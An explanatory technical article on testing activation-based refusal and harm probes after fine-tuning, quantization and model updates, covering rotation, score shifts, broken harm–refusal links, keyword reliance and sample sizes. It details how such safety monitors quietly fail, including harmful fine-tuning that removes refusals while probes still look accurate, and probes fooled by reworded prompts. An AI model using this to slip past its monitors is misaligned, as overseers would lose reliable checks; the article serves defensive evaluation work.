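# Reusing refusal-predicting probes after fine-tuning, quantization and model updates

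## What a refusal probe reads and how models get changed

A refusal probe is a small classifier that uses a chat model's internal activations, taken before the reply begins, to predict whether the model will answer a request or decline it. Developers fit the probe to one version of a model. Later, someone may fine-tune that model, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, or replace it with a newer release. The old probe usually still produces a score for every prompt, so its owner has to decide how far to trust those scores.

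A probe can lose its usefulness in two ways. It may stop detecting the property of the prompt it used to detect, or it may still detect that property even though the property no longer determines whether the model refuses.

### Activations and where to read them

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer computes a vector, the activation. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, there are 28 layers and each activation is 2,048 numbers long. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the step from layer $l$ to the next, for token $i$, as

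$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

The attention part (Attn) brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on one token at a time. Both add their output to a running sum called the residual stream, which most probes read. After the last layer, the model turns the sum at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

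Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so an activation can reflect the whole request only from the request's last token onward. The chat template then adds a few fixed tokens to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's. Probes usually read the activation at the last of these tokens, because the model computes the first token of its reply from it.

Two probes at the same token can read rather different things if they are at different layers. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested 15 instruction-tuned models and read a harm score at this last position, one layer at a time. In the first 40% of layers, the score carried little information about the individual model's own decision. The link between score and decision appeared at around 40–50% of the depth and grew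 stronger towards the final layers.

### From an activation to a prediction

A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation $h$ by a weight, sums the results and adds an offset:

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

If the score $s$ exceeds a threshold, the probe predicts refusal. The weights $w$ and bias $b$ are usually found by logistic regression, which converts $s$ into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, and chooses $w$ and $b$ to fit the probabilities to the labels as closely as possible. For example, suppose an activation has three numbers, $h = (2, -1, 0.5)$, with $w = (1, 0.5, -2)$ and $b = 0.3$. The score is $2 - 0.5 - 1 + 0.3 = 0.8$, which is above a threshold of 0, so the probe predicts refusal. If an update moves the activation for the same prompt to $(1.4, -1, 0.7)$, the score falls to $-0.2$ and the prediction flips, even though the probe is unchanged. The new prediction is correct only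 if the updated model no longer refuses the prompt.

There is a simpler way to get a direction, which involves no fitting at all. Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations within each group, and subtracted:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

They did this at every layer and at every template token after the instruction, which gave many candidate vectors per model. They kept the one that, on a small validation set, best stopped refusals when deleted and caused them when added, with little other change in behaviour. This vector, called the refusal direction, also works as a probe if $w$ is set to $r$, scaled to length 1.

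The two recipes can give different directions, even on the same unchanged model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) found an angle of 63° on Qwen3-1.7B between the difference of means and the direction of a trained probe, both computed from the same last-layer activations. The direction also depends on the choice of prompts. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed 11 refusal directions for Gemma-2-9B-it, one for each category of request, such as hate speech or questions too incomplete to answer. Typical cosine similarities between these directions were 0.4–0.6, or angles of roughly 53° to 66°, though adding any of them still raised refusals in much the same way. The angle between an old direction and a new one is therefore weak evidence about the update unless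 both were computed with the same recipe and prompts.

### AUC

The standard measure of a probe is AUC (also written AUROC), the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose a probe scores two refused prompts 3.0 and 1.0, and three answered prompts 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0. The refused prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one refused and one answered prompt, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

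AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 2 to all five scores leaves it at 0.83. But with a threshold of 1.5, the probe flags one of the three answered prompts before the shift and two after it. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, point out that a model update that moves every score equally leaves AUC unchanged but can still push harmless prompts over the threshold.

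### Can anyone see a refusal coming?

In classic experiments on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, Arditi and colleagues showed that the refusal direction has a causal role in refusal. Removing the component along this direction from every activation made the models stop refusing most of 100 harmful instructions, and adding the direction made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B declined to give the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. Recent work has more directly measured how well a score predicts individual refusals, which is a separate question.

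The best measurements come from Mishra and colleagues, who gave each of 15 models 1,048 prompts and recorded how it responded. They predicted refusal from the total probability the model assigned to eight refusal openers, such as "Sorry" and "Unfortunately", as the first token of its reply. This probability ranked refused prompts above answered ones with an AUC of 0.85–0.95 among harmful prompts and 0.78–0.97 among harmless ones, depending on the model. The two groups are scored separately because any decent harm detector would look like a refusal predictor on a mixed set. A score that compares the activations at the last prompt token with the averages for harmful and harmless examples did about as well, with a median AUC of 0.90 for harmful prompts and 0.89 for harmless ones. A word-count classifier trained on the same examples, without access to the model, scored only 0.62 and 0.58, so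 wording alone predicts some of a model's refusals but far from all.

One weakness is how the study labelled the models' behaviour. Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. Of 135 audited replies to harmful prompts that this rule had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised, or refused in words that were not on the list. Other behaviour labels built this way will have the same noise.

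Kazei found a comparable signal for refusals in which a model admits that it lacks a fact. On 549 questions that Qwen3-1.7B either declined or got wrong, a probe at the last prompt token distinguished the two outcomes with an AUC of 0.944. Its accuracy was 7.4 percentage points above that of the best classifier that saw only the question. The margin was 16.3 points on Gemma 2 2B, but 2.2 points on Llama 3.2 3B, which is within the noise. The result is supporting evidence at most, because the models are small and the refusals are unrelated to safety.

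Any predictor probably struggles with borderline requests. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four large models to state in words whether they would refuse a request, then posed the same request in a fresh conversation. The models' predictions were 80.0% to 95.7% accurate overall, but only 55.6% to 77.8% accurate on requests that a model refused 20–40% of the time. Although the test didn't use activations, its results are a reason to distrust a probe's score on a test set of clear-cut cases.

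### Prompt labels and behaviour labels

A probe learns whatever its labels describe, and "refusal probe" can mean a probe trained on either of two kinds of label. Prompt labels record whether a request should be refused, while behaviour labels record whether the model being probed did refuse it.

In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) found that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refused only 62.7% of the harmful prompts in their evaluation set. A probe that perfectly detected which prompts ought to be refused would flag all of 1,000 such prompts, but the model would answer about 373 of them, so the probe would be wrong more than a third of the time as a predictor of refusal. On a model that refused 99% of harmful prompts, the same probe would mispredict refusal on only 1% of such prompts. If further training then taught that model to comply with everything, the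 probe could still detect harm perfectly, but every refusal it predicted would be wrong.

Published results mix the two labels, whether the prompt is harmful and whether the model refuses, more than their titles suggest. *Do Stop Me Now* (Kainan and Zychlinski, 2025) classified a model's coming reply from the probabilities of its first token, with 97–99.8% accuracy on seven models. But its "refusal" class consists of prompts from a collection of harmful requests and conversations built around them, regardless of how each model replied. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026), the benchmark most directly relevant to changed models, also labels prompts rather than replies. Its "refusal-compliance" probe uses labels that separate unsafe prompts from safe ones that merely sound unsafe, and *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*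 (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) follows the same protocol. Results for these probes show whether a probe can still tell the two kinds of prompt apart after a model changes, but not whether the model still refuses.

Some probes are trained on behaviour labels. In *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026), for example, the label is whether the model produced a refusal, and the probe reads the final prompt token. Joad and colleagues sort prompts by both harmfulness and refusal, which gives four pools: harmful and refused, harmful and answered, harmless and refused, harmless and answered. The second and third pools are the informative ones because the two labels disagree only there. Researchers have also reported that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, which is why one can survive a change that removes the other.

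### The kinds of change

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves an original weight matrix $W$ fixed, trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, and adds their product to it, $W' = W + BA$. At rank 16, the rank Duan used, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix requires about 131,000 trained numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. An operator can keep the addition separate or merge it into $W$, which gives the same model up to rounding. QLoRA trains the addition on top of a model already stored at 4 bits. Training only a few numbers can still change activations a lot, because each modified layer adds its altered output to the residual stream. Fine-tuning is also meant to change behaviour, sometimes including refusal.

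Quantization stores weights at lower precision to save memory. The simplest scheme rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a step size, so with a step of 0.05, a weight of 0.137 becomes 0.15. At 4 bits, only 16 values are available. Each rounding error is tiny, but the errors carry through all later layers and alter the activations a probe reads. Some methods, such as GPTQ and AWQ, quantize only the weights. W8A8 methods also round the activations that enter each matrix multiplication to 8 bits.

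Instruction tuning turns a base model, which only continues text, into one that follows requests. Developers train the model on example dialogues and then usually on preferences between replies. This training also teaches it most of its refusals. A probe fitted to the base model can have good prompt labels, but behaviour labels make little sense because a base model has no settled habit of refusing. A new version of a chat model typically involves another round of this training, and the release may change more than the weights. In one pair of releases that Shire and Kim examined, the vocabulary grew from 32,000 to 32,768 tokens.

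In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher's outputs, either its written answers or its probabilities for each next token. The student often starts out as an existing model. For instance, one version of DeepSeek-R1 is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that learned from the answers of the much larger original. The Llama model is the relevant ancestor for a frozen probe, because the score $w \cdot h$ only exists if the activation has the length the probe expects, and it can only mean the same thing if the layers correspond, which they generally do not between teacher and student. However, the teacher may influence the student's refusals more than the Llama model does.

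### Why the old probe stays in place

Probes are attractive as safeguards because they use activations the model already computes. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their best probes matched language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and that their findings informed probes now running in user-facing versions of Gemini, Google's model. Those probes flag requests for help with cyberattacks and do not predict Gemini's refusals, so they belong in the prompt-label group.

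Running a probe takes little compute, but labelling the data for it takes a lot of work. Cybersecurity experts curated and labelled part of Kramár and colleagues' data, and *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) treats the number of labels as something a team should plan for before it builds anything. Prompt labels stay valid when the model changes, but for behaviour labels somebody has to run each new version on the prompts again and judge its replies.

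Shire and Kim assume that a company sets a probe's threshold once, so that it flags 1% of harmless prompts. A release that the company did not schedule then replaces the underlying model, and the company gets no new labels. It is unclear how common this is in practice. The company is relying on what Duan calls an "implicit contract" that the representation the probe reads will stay the same while the model around it changes.

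## How to test an old probe on a changed model

Testing an old probe means running the same prompts through both versions of the model and comparing the results. Much of the work comes before the change, because an operator may be unable to run the old version afterward.

### Before the change

The operator should save the exact prompts, the chat template and any default system message. In three of the updates that Shire and Kim studied, the text around the user's request changed along with the weights, so they could not separate the effects of the two changes. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, adds a default system message that its predecessor lacked. An operator who keeps the old template can run the new model with both the old and new templates.

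The record also needs the probe's weights, offset and threshold, any means and standard deviations the probe uses to rescale activations, the activations at the probe's layer and token position, and every score. The activations for 1,000 prompts take only about 8 MB if each prompt's activation is 4,096 two-byte numbers.

Test prompts must be different from the ones that trained the probe. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmful examples and then applied a frozen probe, meaning one trained on the original model and left unchanged. Its AUC was 0.892–0.997 on the prompts used to fit it, but 0.824–0.942 on fresh ones. (The first range also covers some lighter fine-tuning, so the comparison is not exact.)

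Finally, the operator should save the original model's replies, the settings that generated them, and the rule for deciding which replies are refusals. Lee and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if its first 400 characters contained a phrase from a fixed list and the text was coherent. They also used Llama Guard, a separate safety model, to rate replies as safe or unsafe. The two methods disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 replies, and 8,917 of these had no refusal phrase but were rated safe. One fine-tuned model, asked for a program to steal company data, repeated the request and added that it "is highly illegal and unethical". The share of unsafe replies is therefore a poor substitute for the share of answered requests, and the operator should apply the same rule to both versions of the model.

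It also helps to run the unchanged model twice to see how much the results vary without any change to the model. Shire and Kim ran one model on two types of graphics card. The activations matched exactly at only one of 17 layers, yet the share of harmless prompts above the threshold changed by less than 0.3% in relative terms. Hardware differences probably have too small an effect to explain a failed probe.

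### After the change

The operator runs the same prompts through the new version and measures four things:

1. The frozen probe's AUC, using the prompt labels.
2. The AUC of the new model's own probe, which the operator trains on the new activations with the same recipe, layer and training prompts. This needs no new labels.
3. The detection and false-alarm rates at the old threshold.
4. The match between the frozen probe's scores and the new model's own refusals, with harmful and harmless prompts scored separately.

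Each of four failures leaves a different pattern in these measurements.

| Failure | Frozen probe's AUC | Own probe's AUC | Error rates at the old threshold | Refusal forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Falls | Holds | Usually worsen | Usually worsen |
| Shift of all scores | Holds | Holds | Change | Ranking holds, but the threshold is wrong |
| Broken link between harm and refusal | Holds | Holds | Hold | Fail |
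| Loss of the signal | Falls | Falls | Usually worsen | Usually worsen |

The threshold for a meaningful fall in AUC is a convention. Duan treats a loss of 0.05 or more as a big drop and an AUC below 0.70 as an operational failure. He considers only probes that started at 0.75 or better. When a loss is close to the threshold, different fits of the same probe can fall on either side of it. In one of Shire and Kim's fine-tuning runs, the largest average loss over five fits of the probe was 0.047, but one of the five fits lost 0.055.

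### Rotation

In a rotation, the model still distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, but along a different direction from the one the probe reads. This can happen without any change in behaviour. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves that, under mild conditions, if two models give identical output scores for every input, the final activations of one are an invertible linear transformation of the other's. The activations can still differ, because the output weights can compensate for the transformation. A frozen probe's weights stay the same, so it could fail on a model that refuses exactly the same requests as before.

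If the signal has moved rather than disappeared, a new probe trained on the changed model recovers the lost accuracy. Duan retrained probes in 42 test cases and recovered a median of 98.1% of the AUC that the frozen probes had lost, so the signal had mostly moved. An operator may then be able to repair the old probe by mapping the changed model's activations back onto the original model's.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, derives the cost of a rotation for an idealised case. Suppose the positive and negative prompts form two round Gaussian clouds with the same spread $\sigma$ in every direction, and their centres lie $d'\sigma$ apart. If the probe reads along the line between the centres, the difference between a random positive score and a random negative one has mean $d'\sigma$ and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2}$.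 AUC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Now let the line between the centres turn by an angle $\theta$ while the probe stays where it is. Along the probe's direction, the distance between the centres shrinks to $d'\sigma\cos\theta$. The spread is still $\sigma$, because the clouds are round. The frozen probe's AUC is therefore

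$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{frozen}} = \Phi\left(\frac{d'\cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

An AUC of 0.93 corresponds to a separation of $d' = 2.09$. A rotation of 30° leaves 87% of that separation and lowers the AUC to about 0.90. A rotation of 60° leaves half of it and an AUC of 0.77, and a rotation of 80° leaves 17% and an AUC of 0.60. At 90° no separation remains and the AUC is 0.50, which is chance.

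The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate the share of separation kept from the two AUCs. If the own probe scores 0.92 and the frozen probe 0.80, the frozen probe has kept 60% of the available separation, as it would after a 53° rotation. This share is often easier to interpret than the difference in AUC, because near the top of the AUC scale a large change in separation changes AUC only slightly.

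### Why the angle alone can mislead

Measuring the angle is not a substitute for testing the probe, because a change in activations affects a linear probe's score only if it has a component along the probe's weights. In the earlier example, a probe with weights $(1, 0.5, -2)$ gave an activation a score of 0.8. If an update adds $(2, 0, 1)$ to that activation, the score changes by $2 + 0 - 2 = 0$. The change is large, but it is at right angles to the weights, so the score stays at 0.8.

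Lee and Kondor call the set of all such directions the "probe-invisible subspace". For a single probe on 4,096 numbers, this subspace has 4,095 dimensions. In a synthetic experiment, they transferred concepts between two sets of activations using only the directions that affected a group of five probes. Accuracy was about 0.99 for concepts within those directions and fell smoothly to chance as a concept rotated out of them.

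The line between the class centres can also turn without lowering the frozen probe's AUC. Suppose the centres are 2 units apart along the probe's weights, with a spread of 1, and an update adds 2 units of separation at right angles. The line turns by 45°, but the centres are still 2 units apart along the frozen probe's weights, so its AUC stays at 0.92. The updated model's own probe can use the separation in both directions, and its AUC rises to 0.98. The formula above would give a lower AUC for the frozen probe because it assumes that the distance between the centres stays constant. In Tsatsos's distilled models, rotations of 30° to 35° changed the AUC on his main test set by only about 0.01 in either direction.

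The angle can also be misleading if it is computed from raw activations, because some coordinates of the residual stream have values far larger than the rest and dominate the cosine. Suppose the direction between the classes is $(100, 1, 0)$ before an update and $(100, 0, 1)$ after it. The raw cosine is 0.9999, an angle of less than 1°. But if the first coordinate also varies 100 times as much from prompt to prompt as the others, it is no more informative than they are. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation gives $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 1)$, which are 60° apart.

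Tsatsos had this problem with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its distilled successor. The raw cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts he held out, but it stayed at about 0.82 when he divided both models' activations by the original model's standard deviations. This rescaling is a sensible default for comparing directions.

Measures that compare whole sets of activations can also miss changes that affect a probe. Shire and Kim found a similarity of at least 0.993 (1 is a perfect match) between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B at every layer they tested, yet the probe's false-alarm rate roughly tripled.

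### A shift of all scores

A uniform shift in scores leaves AUC unchanged but can greatly change the detection and false-alarm rates at a fixed threshold. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, averaging +1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones, and the threshold is 0. The probe detects 84% of harmful prompts and flags 16% of harmless ones. If an update lowers every score by 1, detection falls to 50% and false alarms fall to about 2%, while AUC stays at 0.92. An upward shift of the same size would raise detection to 98% and false alarms to 50%.

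*proxymate* (2026) proves that AUC stays the same under any strictly increasing change of the scores, including uneven stretching. Moving the threshold therefore can never repair a poor ranking.

An operator who checks only AUC can miss both a rise in false alarms and a drop in detection. Shire and Kim measured both failures in probes that detect harmful prompts. When Mistral-7B went from its base version to its instruction-tuned one, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUC fell by only 0.006. Between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the detection rate fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973.

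The false-alarm rate changed by more than a factor of 1.5 in 120 cases, where a case is one layer of one update. Shire and Kim could explain the new rate by a change in the mean score of harmless prompts in only 32 of these cases, but in 103 when they also allowed for a change in the spread. A report of the new scores should therefore include their standard deviation as well as their mean.

The easiest check is to run the saved harmless prompts through the new model and count how many have probe scores at or above the old threshold. In Shire and Kim's tests, this count flagged 93.6% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved, and correctly left 88.6% of the others unflagged. A rule based on Duan's AUC criteria flagged 1.9% of the cases in which the rate had changed that much. The operator needs the saved prompts because the new model's response to them can't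 be determined from old scores alone. The prompts should resemble the traffic for which the operator set the threshold.

### A broken link between recognising harm and refusing

Suppose a probe flags 95 of 100 harmful prompts, and the model originally refuses 95 of the 100. After fine-tuning, the probe still flags the same 95, but the model refuses only 3 of the 100. The probe detects harmful prompts as well as before, but at least 92 of its 95 predictions of refusal are now wrong.

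Such a break can happen because models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. *HARC* (2026) found that the angle between the harmfulness and refusal directions varies with depth, and that in Llama-3.1-8B the two diverge most in the late layers.

A high AUC on prompt labels is not evidence that a model refuses anything. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned six chat models on 100 harmful examples each, which cut refusals of harmful requests from over 90% to near zero. The frozen probes still separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.750–0.995 across 72 combinations of model, layer and training run. Probes trained directly on base models that had never learned to refuse gave similar results, with AUCs of 0.907–0.944.

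Probe scores also shifted in the same experiment. In 49 of the 72 combinations, accuracy at the old threshold was 0.60 or less, where guessing would give 0.50. Accuracy was generally lowest where the average score had shifted most. Resetting the threshold could make many of these probes better harm detectors, but it would not restore the refusals.

Rotation and a broken link can also occur together. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), harmful fine-tuning of five models cut the probability that a reply opened with a refusal from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. Harmfulness-related directions rotated by an average of 54.4°. For a probe with an initial AUC of 0.93, the Gaussian formula would predict an AUC of about 0.80 after that rotation, which might look tolerable if nobody checked the replies.

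As warned earlier, a test set that mixes harmful and harmless prompts can make a probe look better at predicting refusals than it is. Suppose a probe ranks all 100 harmful prompts above 100 harmless ones but has no information about which 3 harmful prompts the model will refuse. On the mixed set, each refused prompt outranks all 100 harmless prompts and, on average, half of the 97 harmful prompts that the model answered. The probe's AUC is therefore $148.5/197$, or 0.75, on the mixed set, but only 0.5 on the harmful prompts alone. Harmless prompts need a separate check because the link between harmfulness and refusal can also break when a model starts refusing requests that the probe correctly scores as harmless.

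### Loss of the signal

If the AUC of the changed model's own probe falls along with the frozen probe's, the new activations at that layer may no longer distinguish the prompts. Duan's retraining results suggest this is uncommon after routine fine-tuning, so simpler explanations are worth ruling out first.

If a new probe trained on the changed model performs poorly, the signal may have moved to another layer, which the operator can check by training probes at several depths. The new probe may also have too little training data, especially if the original probe had more. To check this, the operator can train a probe on the same number of prompts from the original model. That probe should at least match the old probe's AUC on the original model.

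The information may also still be there in a form that a linear probe cannot use. Lee and Kondor constructed activations from two features, each equal to +1 or −1, and asked probes to tell whether the features matched. A linear probe had an accuracy of 0.501, no better than guessing, while a probe that could also multiply coordinates together reached 1.000. So if a probe trained on the changed model fails, that shows only that this kind of probe no longer works at this layer. That is enough reason to retire the old probe, but not to conclude that the model has lost the concept.

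### A control for keyword reading

Harmful and harmless test prompts often use different words, and a probe may do little more than detect that difference. Lee and colleagues compared AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests, with ordinary instructions from a set called Alpaca. A classifier using only word counts had an AUC of 0.992, which leaves almost no room for a probe to do better.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case that probes rely on wording. Its probes were over 98% accurate on test prompts from the same datasets as the training prompts, but simple classifiers that counted words and short phrases mostly exceeded 95%. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63–92% of the rewritten prompts. They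 also flagged 40–80% of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

On harmful prompts from collections that the probes had not trained on, accuracy fell to between 0% and 43%. This last result is harder to interpret because each collection contained only harmful prompts, and accuracy on a single class depends entirely on the threshold. The scores may have shifted, the probes may have become worse at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones, or both. The results on the rewritten prompts are better evidence that the probes had learned the phrasing.

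A probe's reliance on keywords is a particular problem when the model changes. A text-only classifier never uses the model, so its scores stay the same after any update. A probe that mostly tracks wording may therefore also look stable, even if the other signals it used have disappeared. The operator should train a text-only classifier on the probe's training prompts, test both on the same test prompts, and report how much better the probe performs than the classifier on each version of the model.

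How much a probe outperforms a text-only classifier depends heavily on the test set. On XSTest, which pairs unsafe requests with safe ones that contain the same alarming words, Tsatsos's base-model probes had AUCs of 0.878–0.931, compared with 0.728 for his best text-only classifier. On a second set of harmful and harmless-but-alarming requests, the probes scored 0.669–0.840 and the text classifier scored 0.640, so the weakest probe barely beat it. Probes can detect more than keywords, but a single test set is not enough to establish how much more.

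### How many prompts are enough?

With 100 positive and 100 negative prompts, AUC is an average over 10,000 pairs. The pairs reuse the same 200 prompts, so they carry much less information than 10,000 independent comparisons would. For $n_1$ positives and $n_0$ negatives, adding up the variance of each pair and its covariance with every pair that shares a prompt gives

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}$$

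where $A$ is the AUC, $Q_1$ is the chance that two random positives both outrank one negative, and $Q_2$ is the chance that one positive outranks two random negatives. If the scores in each class follow an exponential distribution, a common working assumption, then $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$. For an AUC of 0.93, the standard error comes to about 0.019. Equal Gaussian classes would give a slightly smaller 0.017.

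A rough 95% interval for the AUC is therefore 0.89 to 0.97, which is wide enough that the full drop from a 30° rotation could go unnoticed. Using 400 prompts per class halves the standard error. Comparing both versions on the same prompts also helps, because a prompt that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other. To get a 95% interval for the change in AUC, the operator can draw a new set from the test prompts at random with replacement, compute both versions' AUCs on it, subtract, repeat this 1,000 times, and take the middle 95% of the differences. Tsatsos did this with 1,974 prompts. For Qwen2.5-14B, the interval for the AUC was 0.048 wide, while the interval for its change after distillation was 0.022 wide.

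Estimating error rates at a threshold takes more prompts, especially when errors are rare. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. This chance is 5% when $p \approx 3/n$. So a probe that raises no false alarms on 100 harmless prompts could still have a false-alarm rate of about 3%, and lowering that bound to 1% takes 300 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

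Sampling variation also affects the threshold. With 1,000 harmless prompts, the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate sits near the tenth-highest score, and a count of 10 typically varies by about 3 from sample to sample. Shire and Kim compared the error after each update with the variation already present in the old model. On one dataset, they could confirm damage in two of seven updates at a 1% false-alarm target, and in six of seven at 5%.

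The precision of a refusal probe's AUC depends mainly on the size of the smaller group, refused or answered prompts. If the new model refuses 3 of 100 harmful prompts, an AUC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.12, and if it refuses none, the AUC is undefined. More clear-cut harmful requests would add few refusals on such a model, so it is more useful to label borderline requests, or any others that the model still refuses some of the time.

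## After ordinary fine-tuning

Most fine-tuning has nothing to do with safety. A company trains a chat model on general instructions or on examples of its own task, and expects the rest of the model's behaviour to stay the same. But this training can shift the model's activations, making a frozen refusal probe less accurate. Separately, it can make the model refuse fewer requests, even when every training example is harmless.

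### How often frozen probes lose accuracy

The broadest evidence on accuracy comes from Duan, who trained probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and applied them unchanged to modified copies. The probes read the last prompt token at layers 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24. Duan tested four detection tasks and calls each one a monitor. The harmfulness monitor separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the privacy monitor detects personal information in a text. The high-stakes monitor uses artificial prompts built from matched templates. The refusal-compliance monitor uses XSTest, the set of unsafe requests and safe requests that sound unsafe.

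He fine-tuned three LoRA adapters for each model: one for general instruction following, one for refusal and other safety behaviour, and one for rewriting text to remove personal information. He tested each adapter both kept separate from the model's weights and merged into them, and trained a QLoRA version of the safety adapter. He also tested five kinds of quantization, which brought the number of updates to 12. He fitted each probe five times, on different subsamples of the training prompts.

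A "cell" in this benchmark is one combination of model, monitor, update, layer and fit. The full design has 2 × 4 × 12 × 6 × 5 = 2,880 cells. Three quantized versions of Gemma were not publicly available, which left 2,520 cells, 1,680 of them involving fine-tuning. As before, a big drop is an AUC loss of at least 0.05, and an operational failure is an AUC below 0.70 after the update.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Operational failures |
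|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Quantization alone rarely caused a big drop, so fine-tuning is the main danger here. Merging an adapter made almost no difference, and the same cells failed whether or not it was merged, so an operator can test whichever version is easier to run.

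The median LoRA cell lost less than 0.05, but about one in seven ended below 0.70. Probes lost accuracy at most depths, so moving the probe to another layer is not a dependable precaution. The results also don't depend on a single training run, because the median change varied by at most 0.024 across three safety adapters trained with different random seeds. In a smaller comparison of 12 cells, probes that read the model's reply lost 0.082, compared with 0.030 for probes that read the prompt.

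Duan concludes that QLoRA is the most damaging update, but the QLoRA row contains only a safety adapter, while the LoRA rows also include the instruction and privacy adapters. Harmfulness probes, for example, lost far more accuracy after safety training than after privacy training. The content of the training may therefore explain some or all of the gap between QLoRA and LoRA.

In the previous section, retrained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. That median pools all four monitors, so it is weaker evidence about any one of them.

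### What the low refusal figure is worth

The refusal-compliance probes were by far the most stable of the four. The table below gives Duan's results by monitor. The last column shows how much of the separation between the two classes the probe lost, as a share, calculated from the median change in AUC with the Gaussian formula from the previous section.

| Monitor | Median original AUC | Median change | Big drops | Operational failures | Separation lost (approx.) |
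|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% | 31% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% | 12% |
| High-stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% | 12% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% | 8% |

The refusal-compliance probes look less exceptional after the conversion. A probe that starts at 0.993 has to lose about 35% of its separation to count as a big drop, while one that starts at 0.848 has to lose only 19%. The choice of measure therefore explains part of the sevenfold spread in big drops. The ranking stays the same after the conversion, though the gap between refusal-compliance and harmfulness is modest.

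The 7.9% also understates the risk from fine-tuning, because a third of each monitor's 630 cells are quantized models, which rarely had big drops. The refusal-compliance monitor had 50 big drops in total. Quantized models had only 16 across all four monitors, so at least 34 of the 50 came from the 420 fine-tuned cells. This puts the monitor's big-drop rate after fine-tuning between 8% and 12%. The same calculation for the privacy monitor gives 82% to 86%.

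The test set is also small. XSTest has 450 prompts, so a 30% test split contains about 135, of which roughly 60 are unsafe. With false alarms held at 1%, the median refusal-compliance probe lost 3.3 percentage points of detection, or about two unsafe prompts. At 5%, it lost 1.7 points, or about one prompt. At an AUC of 0.94, the standard error on such a split is about 0.022, although comparing both versions on the same prompts reduces it somewhat. All 630 cells rely on this one small set of test prompts, so they are much less informative than 630 independent trials.

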